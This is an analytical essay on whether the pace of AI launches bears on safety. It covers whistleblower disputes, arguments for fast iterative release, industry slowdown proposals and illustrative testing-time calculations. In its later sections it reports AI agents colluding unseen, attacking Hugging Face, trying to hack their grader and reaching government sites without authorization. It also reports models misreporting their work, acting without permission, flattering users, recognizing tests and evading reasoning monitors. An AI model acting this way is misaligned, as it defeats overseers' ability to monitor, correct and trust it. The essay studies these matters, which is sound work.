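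Few people could turn down that much money, and the public would never have heard from those who signed and kept their promise. After the agreements became known in May, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce them, which Mowshowitz considers much weaker than revoking them. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, credited the company for the change but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to FinGaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 open letter did so anonymously.

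Motive matters more for some complaints than for others. Anyone could check what the exit paperwork said, whatever they thought of Kokotajlo. Markov also alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the agreements, and that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen". To believe him about the charter, a reader has to trust his judgment of other people's sincerity. Strategic objections depend on such judgments much more often than reports of failed tests do. That is a fair reason to handle them differently, and perhaps to ask who is making them, but not to dismiss them.

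### Who gets to decide

A company's managers and directors have legal authority to choose its strategy and answer for the results. If every objection to a launch date opened a safety case that had to be closed before launch, a single employee could hold up any product she disliked. With 60 objections a quarter, the company might never release anything. Some whistleblower laws exclude disagreements over policy for much the same reason.

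Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a related argument in reply to the June 2024 letter. He accepted that AI companies needed some form of whistleblower protection, but he objected to the letter's fourth request, which would protect employees who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed. Achiam called the policy "arbitrarily broad and underdefined" and said that it would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He wrote that companies had long let their staff worry about AI in public on the understanding that they kept confidential material private, and he feared that the letter would damage that trust. Mowshowitz, who sympathizes with the signers, also thought that the fourth request was "asking a lot" and not obviously a good idea.

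Achiam was writing about secrets and did not discuss how a company should sort its complaints, but his worry applies here too. The more a label allows people to do, the more it matters who can apply it and to what. An employee who can call any strategic decision a risk and then publish confidential documents about it has a great deal of power over her employer.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more restrained than "carte blanche" suggests. The signers accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. But Achiam had a point, because until a company set up such a process, employees would decide for themselves when to go public.

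The fear of a veto is easier to answer, because a company can let an objection reach the board without letting it stop a launch. OpenAI's SSC can already halt a release, and it could still read a complaint about the schedule and do nothing. If the board is responsible for strategy, it should hear claims that the strategy is dangerous. Directors can't exercise their authority well if only the executives whose plans are in question brief them.

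Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his time at OpenAI suggests that staff can find it hard to take even a narrow complaint to the board. While on the Superalignment team, he wrote a memo warning that the company was not protecting its models and technical secrets well enough against espionage. This is a safety objection by almost any definition because it concerns a particular safeguard. According to Mowshowitz's summary of a 2024 interview with Aschenbrenner, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident and was officially warned for doing so. OpenAI later fired him. The company said he had leaked information, but he says someone told him that he would only have received a warning if not for the memo. OpenAI had not responded to his account when Mowshowitz wrote. If the account is accurate, classifying his complaint as a safety concern would have done little to protect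 him.

Executives' authority over pace may also change. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and he wants governments to help companies agree on limits to the rate of progress. His second essay proposes legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. If Congress passed such a law, an employee who complained that her company was moving too fast might be reporting a crime or a civil violation, and her managers could no longer tell her that the schedule was theirs to set.

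## The case that speed and revenue reduce risk

Some executives argue that frequent releases and high revenue make AI safer. If they are right, when an employee asks to delay a launch for safety reasons, the delay may increase the risk. The executives make four main arguments, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

### Finding failures in use

Altman argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that the public will find flaws OpenAI's testers miss. This argument rests largely on the public having far more conversations with a model than testers can. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations with it have about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. If the public then holds a million conversations a day, the failure will happen about ten times on the first day, and somebody will probably report it. Users also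 try things that no tester would think of. To limit the harm, the company can start with 1% of its users and add more as it fixes what they find.

But users find the failures by suffering them. Ten bad answers about a tax return do little enough harm to be an acceptable way of learning that the model is bad at tax, but ten good answers about how to spread a virus would do too much harm to justify the lesson. This is why Robinson thought the method worked only while failures stayed small.

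Releasing in stages also takes time. With 1% of the traffic, the failure in this example would turn up about once every ten days. A company that moved to the next stage after three days would have had only a one-in-four chance of seeing it. A developer that rushes through the stages may learn very little, so the argument supports many small steps with a pause after each.

Some of the worst failures also happen before any release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so the public had no chance to find the flaw first. Anthropic has recently moved away from iterative deployment too. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in November the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, automated filters for dangerous requests. A company that fully trusted iterative deployment would release the models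 and use what happened to improve the filters.

### Giving society time to adjust

In a February 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans, Altman argued that a gradual transition to very powerful AI was better than a sudden one, because people and governments need experience of a technology before they can adapt to it or regulate it. He also thought that starting sooner might make the transition smoother. If the computing power available for training doubles every year, a developer that trains a new model each year doubles the computing power it uses each time, while one that stops for three years and then uses everything available increases it eightfold in one step. Researchers call the unused capacity an overhang. The risk of such a jump is a serious objection to a pause during which companies keep buying chips, though a slowdown that also covered chip purchases would largely avoid it.

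But releasing models gradually does not mean developing them slowly. A legislature that sees twelve small releases in a year gets earlier warning than one that sees a single large release in December, but both face the same amount of change by the end of the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If institutions are that slow, dividing the same progress into smaller steps won't help them much.

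The jumps in capability between releases may also be getting larger. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR, which had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, attributed much of the speedup to AI itself. Before releasing its best model, a developer may use it extensively to build the next one. People can't adapt to a system they don't know about, even if the company updates its chatbot often.

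### Paying for research

A frontier model costs far more to train than a university can afford, so many alignment experiments are possible only at companies that sell products. Revenue pays for the chips and the salaries. Anthropic, for example, had more technical staff to move into safety work than a small nonprofit would have. It raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. According to Parekh, it said in the same month that it had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following.

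On the other hand, until November the same revenue had been paying those people to make Anthropic's models more capable. Suppose a company has $1 billion to spend and puts 10% into safety. If its revenue then doubles but the safety share falls to 6%, the safety budget grows from $100 million to $120 million, while spending on everything else grows from $900 million to $1.88 billion. The company can truthfully say that it spends more on safety than ever, but for each safety dollar it now spends almost $16 on other things, up from $9.

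Leike's team ran short of computing power at a company that had plenty. So although revenue makes safety research possible, executives still have to decide to fund it, and pursuing revenue can influence that decision. Amodei seems to agree. Quartz reports that he has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

The funding argument is also a poor guide to the timing of any particular launch. A developer's need for customers doesn't imply that it should release a model in June rather than September. To justify the earlier date, someone would have to show that three months of extra sales would improve safety more than three months of extra testing.

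### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic exists because its founders believed that a careful developer could make the whole industry safer. Amodei argues in his November essay that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, so it helps to have a frontier developer that makes good ones. Other companies can copy its published safety methods, and they have to match its practices if they want the same recruits. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

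Some independent evidence supports this. TIME reports that Anthropic was the first developer to commit to building safeguards in proportion to a new model's risks before training it, and that OpenAI and DeepMind later made similar commitments. But a policy is fairly easy to copy, and the example doesn't show that competitors would also copy a practice that puts them at a disadvantage, such as giving up a lead.

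A company at the frontier also adds to the competition, and Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether the company reduces overall risk depends on whom it displaces and whom it influences. Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careful newcomer has a 1% chance.

| What the newcomer does | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
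|---|---|
| Stays out | 5.9% |
| Takes the place of one of the three | 4.9% |
| Joins as a fourth developer | 6.8% |
| Joins as a fourth and persuades the others to cut their risk to 1.5% | 5.4% |

The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the developers' risks as independent. The newcomer reduces overall risk only if it has enough influence to offset the risk it adds as another developer. If its arrival made the other three hurry, their risk would rise above 2%, and the newcomer would have to offset that increase too. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead. That belief is hard to test because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

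ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". As they see it, if they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Staff at every developer can reason this way at once, each group believing that the others are less conscientious, and all the developers then keep racing even if every one would prefer to slow down.

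Amodei has also acknowledged that power can make even a careful company dangerous. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", because they control large datacenters and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

### A disagreement about direction

The people who make these arguments all claim that pace or money changes the level of risk. They therefore agree with Leike and Robinson that a launch schedule matters to safety, and disagree about which schedule is safer. An executive who answers an employee's complaint about the schedule by saying that early release is the best way to find flaws has accepted that the complaint is about safety. To dismiss it as unrelated to safety, the executive would need evidence that the schedule makes no difference or that its good and bad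 effects cancel out.

If it is disputed whether speed raises or reduces risk, complaints about excessive caution can be safety concerns too. Suppose a developer holds back a model that is very good at finding security flaws for three months. An engineer objects that hospitals could have used the model in that time to repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. Anyone who classes "we are moving too fast" as a safety concern has to class her objection as one too. A company that recorded only the topic of each complaint might then mistake ten complaints about moving too fast and ten about moving too slowly for twenty signs of the same problem.

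These arguments also involve different kinds of speed. Iterative deployment requires frequent releases, while the argument for having a careful company at the frontier requires that company to keep up with its rivals. A developer could update its products every week but train much stronger models less often. Someone can therefore support iterative deployment and still want AI to advance more slowly. Altman publicly took roughly that position in September 2026.

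### The September proposal

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he explained why he had changed his mind about speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

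His other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is for a period that starts in March 2027.

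He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. They would examine both Anthropic's training process and its finished models. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, but a developer is more likely to keep to an agreed pace if it can trust that its competitors are doing so too.

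Agreements between AI companies to limit progress are legally difficult, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. Amodei asked the U.S. government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. The government would only have to permit these conversations, not join them. Constantin points out that the European Union has been unable to offer an equivalent since 2004, when it abolished individual exemptions.

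The other leaders responded within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). His reported replies set no limit on how fast OpenAI would improve its models. According to the same story, OpenAI had put off going public that year while it continued its safety work, which would spare it some pressure from shareholders.

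Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" and made no commitment in that reply. Berkowitz notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centers. Parekh lists Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, among those who agreed that day, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a dissenter. Agreeing that the industry should slow down is easy, so Altman's promise about evaluators is better evidence of a change than anything Hassabis or Musk said. The promise is also a good example of the Race to the Top, since a competitor matched Anthropic's commitment on the day it was made.

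### Critics of the proposal

Most of the critics asked who would gain. Berkowitz quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. President Trump also pushed back on the idea, and Parekh writes that the administration called it a hoax.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts more of Amodei's argument than Palihapitiya does. He strongly agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and had been preparing to sell shares on the basis of a $30 trillion market. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Amodei had presented this as an advantage of coordination, writing that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf therefore objects to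 letting the companies set the pace, and his objection would still apply if slowing down were a very good idea.

The waiver also had opponents. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of a group of antitrust experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. One warned that industries had long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already work together on safety more than the debate implies. If so, the lack of a waiver is a weaker excuse for delay than it seems.

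On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' fears are fake. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that a waiver would be necessary, Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

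### What had changed by December

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a committee of each board to evaluate the auditors' reports. Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed. Huang, who had opposed the slowdown, also signed, and the promises were compatible with his opposition. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

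Anthropic went further on November 30. It delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to strengthen security and improve alignment, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. It also began requiring its researchers to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help make later models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work right away. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that he described Anthropic's steps as experiments and not permanent commitments. By then, Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators.

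Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind it. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading is weak evidence of what shareholders would accept if a delay made the company lose its lead. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, wondered whether anyone else would do the same.

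### Does this end the argument?

Given what Altman and Amodei have said, an executive at OpenAI or Anthropic would now find it hard to tell an employee that pace has no bearing on safety. The executive could still argue that a particular launch was slow enough, since both leaders were talking about the growth of capabilities across the industry.

Classifying these disputes is harder. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had caused the six-week delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Suppose an Anthropic engineer had written to her managers in October asking for the same delay for the same reason. She would have had no failed test to report, so her objection would have been strategic, and a compliance team might have told her that the training schedule was a business decision. A month later, her chief executive chose that delay and publicly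 explained it as a safety measure. People who want disputes over pace classified as safety concerns can fairly ask why her letter wouldn't have been one.

Advocates of separation can reasonably answer that a decision can have a safety reason and still be strategic. Amodei weighed the safety risk against the risk of losing ground to competitors and chose a date, which is how executives make strategy. He didn't file a safety report or ask an investigator to look into the schedule.

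Under antitrust law, a decision made for safety can also be a commercial restraint. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the U.S. Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. One of the Chamber's experts thought this case might prevent agencies from weighing AI safety against harm to competition. A judge could therefore fully believe Amodei's warnings and still treat an agreement to slow down as a commercial restraint.

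Anthropic's new 14-day waiting period turns some complaints about strategy into reports that a particular safeguard was breached. For example, if an employee reports that colleagues used a new model to improve its successor on the ninth day, anyone with the logs can check whether they did. A complaint that 14 days is too short is still an objection to strategy, though the employee can now quote Anthropic's chief executive in support.

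## Does a faster release schedule raise risk?

An employee who tells her managers that two weeks is too short to test a model is predicting that, with another week or two, testers would find a flaw that the public will otherwise find first. Whether she is right depends on how quickly testers find flaws. What happens to the flaws they miss determines how much this matters.

### What two more weeks would catch

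In a hypothetical case, one launch in ten has a certain kind of dangerous flaw, and testers find such a flaw at a constant rate of 0.5 a week. The chance that they still haven't found it after t weeks is e^(−0.5t), which is 36.8% after two weeks and 13.5% after four. A company that launches six models a year and tests each for four weeks would miss about 6 × 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.08 flaws a year, or one every twelve years. With 12 launches a year and two weeks of testing each, it would miss about 0.44 a year, or one every two and a quarter years.

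| Launches a year | Weeks of testing for each | Chance of missing a flaw | Missed flaws a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 13.5% | 0.08 |
| 12 | 4 | 13.5% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 2 | 36.8% | 0.22 |
| 12 | 2 | 36.8% | 0.44 |

In this example, shortening the tests increases missed flaws more than adding launches does. Doubling the launches doubles the number of missed flaws, while halving the testing time multiplies it by 2.7. The extra launches might be harmless. If the company spreads the same year's changes over 12 models instead of six, each model contains half as much that is new, and perhaps only one launch in 20 has a flaw. With four weeks of testing for each model, the company would again miss 0.08 flaws a year. So an employee who objects to the number of launches has a weaker case than one who objects to the testing time for each launch, unless the launches come so often that the same testers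 have to hurry.

The rate of 0.5 a week isn't fixed either. A company that doubled its testers, or automated half their work, might find flaws twice as fast, and then two weeks of testing would find as many as four do now. That would not help with flaws that show up only after long use, or with flaws that nobody is looking for. In the second case the rate is zero, so the tests would miss the flaw however long they lasted. OpenAI has had trouble with both kinds.

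### How long a flaw stays in use

Defenders of speed would say that the table should also count how long each missed flaw lasts, since it does harm only until somebody fixes it. This is part of the case for iterative deployment. Suppose the slower company takes eight weeks to notice and fix each flaw it misses. It misses about 0.08 flaws a year, so its customers can expect about 0.65 weeks of exposure a year. The faster company misses far more flaws, but if it fixes each one in a week, its customers can expect only 0.44 weeks. Its customers have less exposure as long as it fixes flaws more than 5.4 times as quickly as the slower company.

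Frequent launches explain only part of this speed advantage. If both companies saved their fixes for the next scheduled launch, the one with 12 launches a year would deliver them only twice as fast as the one with six. The rest of the advantage has to come from watching closely for problems and being able to withdraw a model overnight, and a company with a slow schedule can do both.

The exposure calculation also assumes that harm builds up gradually. If a flaw does all its harm the first time it causes a failure, as when a database is stolen, a quick fix only prevents a repeat, and the faster company is then about five times as dangerous.

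Some releases also can't be undone. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so the company can't take it back once copies are on other people's computers. In July 2025, OpenAI was a week from releasing such a model when Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes the company's Aidan Clark: "This one can't be deprecated." Defenders of speed should welcome Clark's reasoning, because a company that relies on fixing problems after release ought to test longest when it won't be able to.

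### From six months to a few days

The best-known account of shortened safety testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the paper that a week had been enough to complete them, but that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

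In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a trend toward shorter safety testing at OpenAI. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but people who did the work said that staff and outside groups now sometimes had only days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into the tests. If a flaw takes eight weeks to find on average, and the chance of finding it is constant over time, a one-week test will miss it 88% of the time. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

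That reply may be correct for some of the tests. A computer can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight, so a test that once took a human team a month can be shortened without losing anything. Automation is less help to an expert trying to think of a question nobody has asked yet. Both newspapers also relied largely on anonymous sources, who may have been the unhappiest people on their teams. But OpenAI didn't dispute that testing had become shorter, only that the shorter testing was worse.

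Outside evaluators have also complained about having too little time. METR tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. It wrote that it had done the testing in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that the model could probably do more than the tests had shown.

Evaluators have since gained much better access, at least at Anthropic, but competition still limits what the public learns from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

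### The update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything. It praised bad ideas, fed people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later the company began to withdraw it.

OpenAI then published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong. It had changed several parts of the model's training at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together the changes had weakened whatever was limiting the flattery. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, so it had only their impressions to weigh against the favorable results. The company released the new version and later called this the wrong decision.

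Both sides of the argument about pace can cite this episode. Another month of the same automated tests would not have found the problem, because none of them looked for it. Testers noticed it early enough to act on, and more time would have helped only if someone had used it to follow up on what they said. But following up on a vague worry is the kind of work people skip when a launch is close. OpenAI's account doesn't settle whether the launch date influenced the decision.

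Iterative deployment worked about as well here as its supporters could hope, because the public found the flaw over a weekend and OpenAI could reverse the update quickly. Still, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week by then, and the update reached some of them at bad moments in their lives.

### Escapes during testing

The most serious incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face in July, involved models that no customer had used. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been working together for months before the attack without the staff's knowledge. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or experiment in which models could use tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, judging by tests the company ran afterwards, the safeguards it was already using for customers would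 have prevented the incident.

OpenAI had not applied those safeguards to its own research, and it has not said that this was to save time. But its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run, and OpenAI says that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company in a hurry has a reason to put off safeguards that slow its research. This is the best support in the 2026 record for a link between pace and risk, though it rests on an inference about motive and concerns the pace of research more than launch dates.

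The incidents suggest that a later launch with more weeks of insecure testing might have been more dangerous than an earlier one. In the table above, a week of testing has only benefits, but a capable model can do harm during that week if the test is badly secured. OpenAI seems to have recognized this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that members of OpenAI's technical staff said in August that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security.

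According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic insisted a few days before OpenAI announced its August pause that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, but it later took steps to pause training too. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its experiments from the internet and extend its monitoring, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert, they are supposed to stop the experiment.

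If that works, OpenAI has cut its response time from months to about an hour, which probably matters more than any change it could make to a launch date. It hasn't always worked, since one model got past OpenAI's tightened internet controls. In late September the company again paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had by then disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI also notified over 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

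### The launch OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

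OpenAI doesn't always put its schedule first. It gave up a more capable model within weeks of its launch, and did so the day before its annual developer conference, when it would presumably have wanted something new to present. The timing also had advantages for OpenAI, because its executives were due at the White House that day to discuss safety. Developers had held back other launches too. OpenAI had slowed Astra in August, and Anthropic had chosen in June to release a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity.

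A cancelled launch is weak evidence that a company tests for long enough. In the illustrative model, a company that tests for four weeks catches about 86% of dangerous flaws and one that tests for two weeks catches 63%, so both will sometimes cancel a launch. One caught flaw therefore raises the odds that a company is the one that tests for four weeks by a factor of only about 1.4. The flaws that testing missed would be much more informative, but nobody knows about them yet.

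The cancellation also shows that a new version can be less safe than the old one, even when it comes from the same company a few weeks later. That is a reason to test every version properly rather than assume a small update carries little risk.

### Better scores, and models that suspect a test

Executives at both companies have argued that capability and safety don't fundamentally conflict, because more powerful models also tend to be better at doing what users want. But Nolan adds that a powerful model can do more damage when it fails to do so.

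GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, is the best example on their side. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard or impossible hacking exercises to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do this in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. (The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol, which makes little difference to the comparison.) Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

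So a developer on a fast schedule made a large improvement in a short time. The schedule's role in that improvement is less clear. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running research projects. It had also delayed parts of the model's development to strengthen its safeguards, so someone who favors slowing down could cite Astra as a success for delay.

A score of zero also does not rule out failures in use. If a company runs 100 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and a model used by millions of people will encounter far more than 100 situations where it could misbehave. The tests also change. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the system card for Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model, saying that it had updated some of its alignment tests. This is good practice, but anyone comparing several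 models over time has to check that they were all given the same tests.

A more serious problem is that newer models more often show signs of recognizing that they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the system card for the models that OpenAI released in November. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more of these signs. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and OpenAI's new safeguards depend partly on such monitors. Both new models were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. This resembles one of the faults that contributed to GPT-6.1's failure, though the system card describes it as a known limitation rather than a reason to hold the models back.

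Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the models' work to become more demanding. He may be too pessimistic about the scores, because a model can recognize a test and behave well for good reasons. But if a model hides its flaws when it suspects a test, and this halves the rate at which testers find them, four weeks of testing will find only as many flaws as two weeks used to. The company would need eight weeks to find as many as it used to find in four.

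### A launch every two weeks

OpenAI publishes a safety document with most of its models, which makes it possible to count its launches in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| October 7 | Updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| October 30 | GPT-Rosalind-6, for the life sciences |
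| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The first date comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The second comes from *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) by Gangwar, who calls the pace "breakneck". The others are the publication dates of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (all 2026).

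That is a release every 15 days on average. Tech Brew counted more than 20 model updates in the year to February 2026, or about one every 18 days, so the pace of launches has probably not changed much, though the two counts may not include the same things. The gap between two launches also doesn't show how long either model was tested, since a company can test several at once.

The gain in capability from each new model has grown. METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and as much as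 27 hours by November 2026.

At the new rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old rate. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out 75 days apart, the trend alone would imply an increase of about 60%. A company that kept the same launch calendar and the same number of weeks for testing would therefore be asking its testers to deal with a much bigger change each time. Tests also go out of date faster. If a good set of tests takes six months to build, new models will have three times the time horizon of the ones it was meant for by the time it is ready.

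These figures are uncertain. METR warned in January that its trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included, and that it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such trends greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He finds that when models must succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes on its own research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's.

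Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI is about to replace a research department, but it is less reassuring about the dangers OpenAI tests for. Real research is messy, and it is often hard to tell whether it has succeeded. Breaking into a computer is more like a benchmark, because the attacker knows at once whether it has worked.

### No slow company to compare with

None of these cases can show how much a faster schedule raises risk, because there is no set of similar launches that differed only in how long the company tested them. OpenAI was moving quickly and had more serious incidents in 2026 than in 2023, but its models had also become far more capable. After July, its staff were also looking harder for trouble, so they would tend to find more of it. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic wouldn't help much, since both were racing and both had models that acted without permission.

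The cases that reach the public are also unrepresentative. Newspapers cover a one-week test when somebody is angry about it, but not when everyone was satisfied. They also don't cover a flaw missed during six months of careful work, unless it does some damage.

Judging a release schedule by its results would take too long. In the illustrative model, the company with 12 launches and two weeks' testing misses more than five times as many dangerous flaws as the one with six launches and four weeks' testing. Yet it has about a 64% chance of getting through a given year without missing one, compared with 92% for the slower company. Five years without missing a dangerous flaw would be only modest evidence that a company was the careful one, and by then it would be selling different models.

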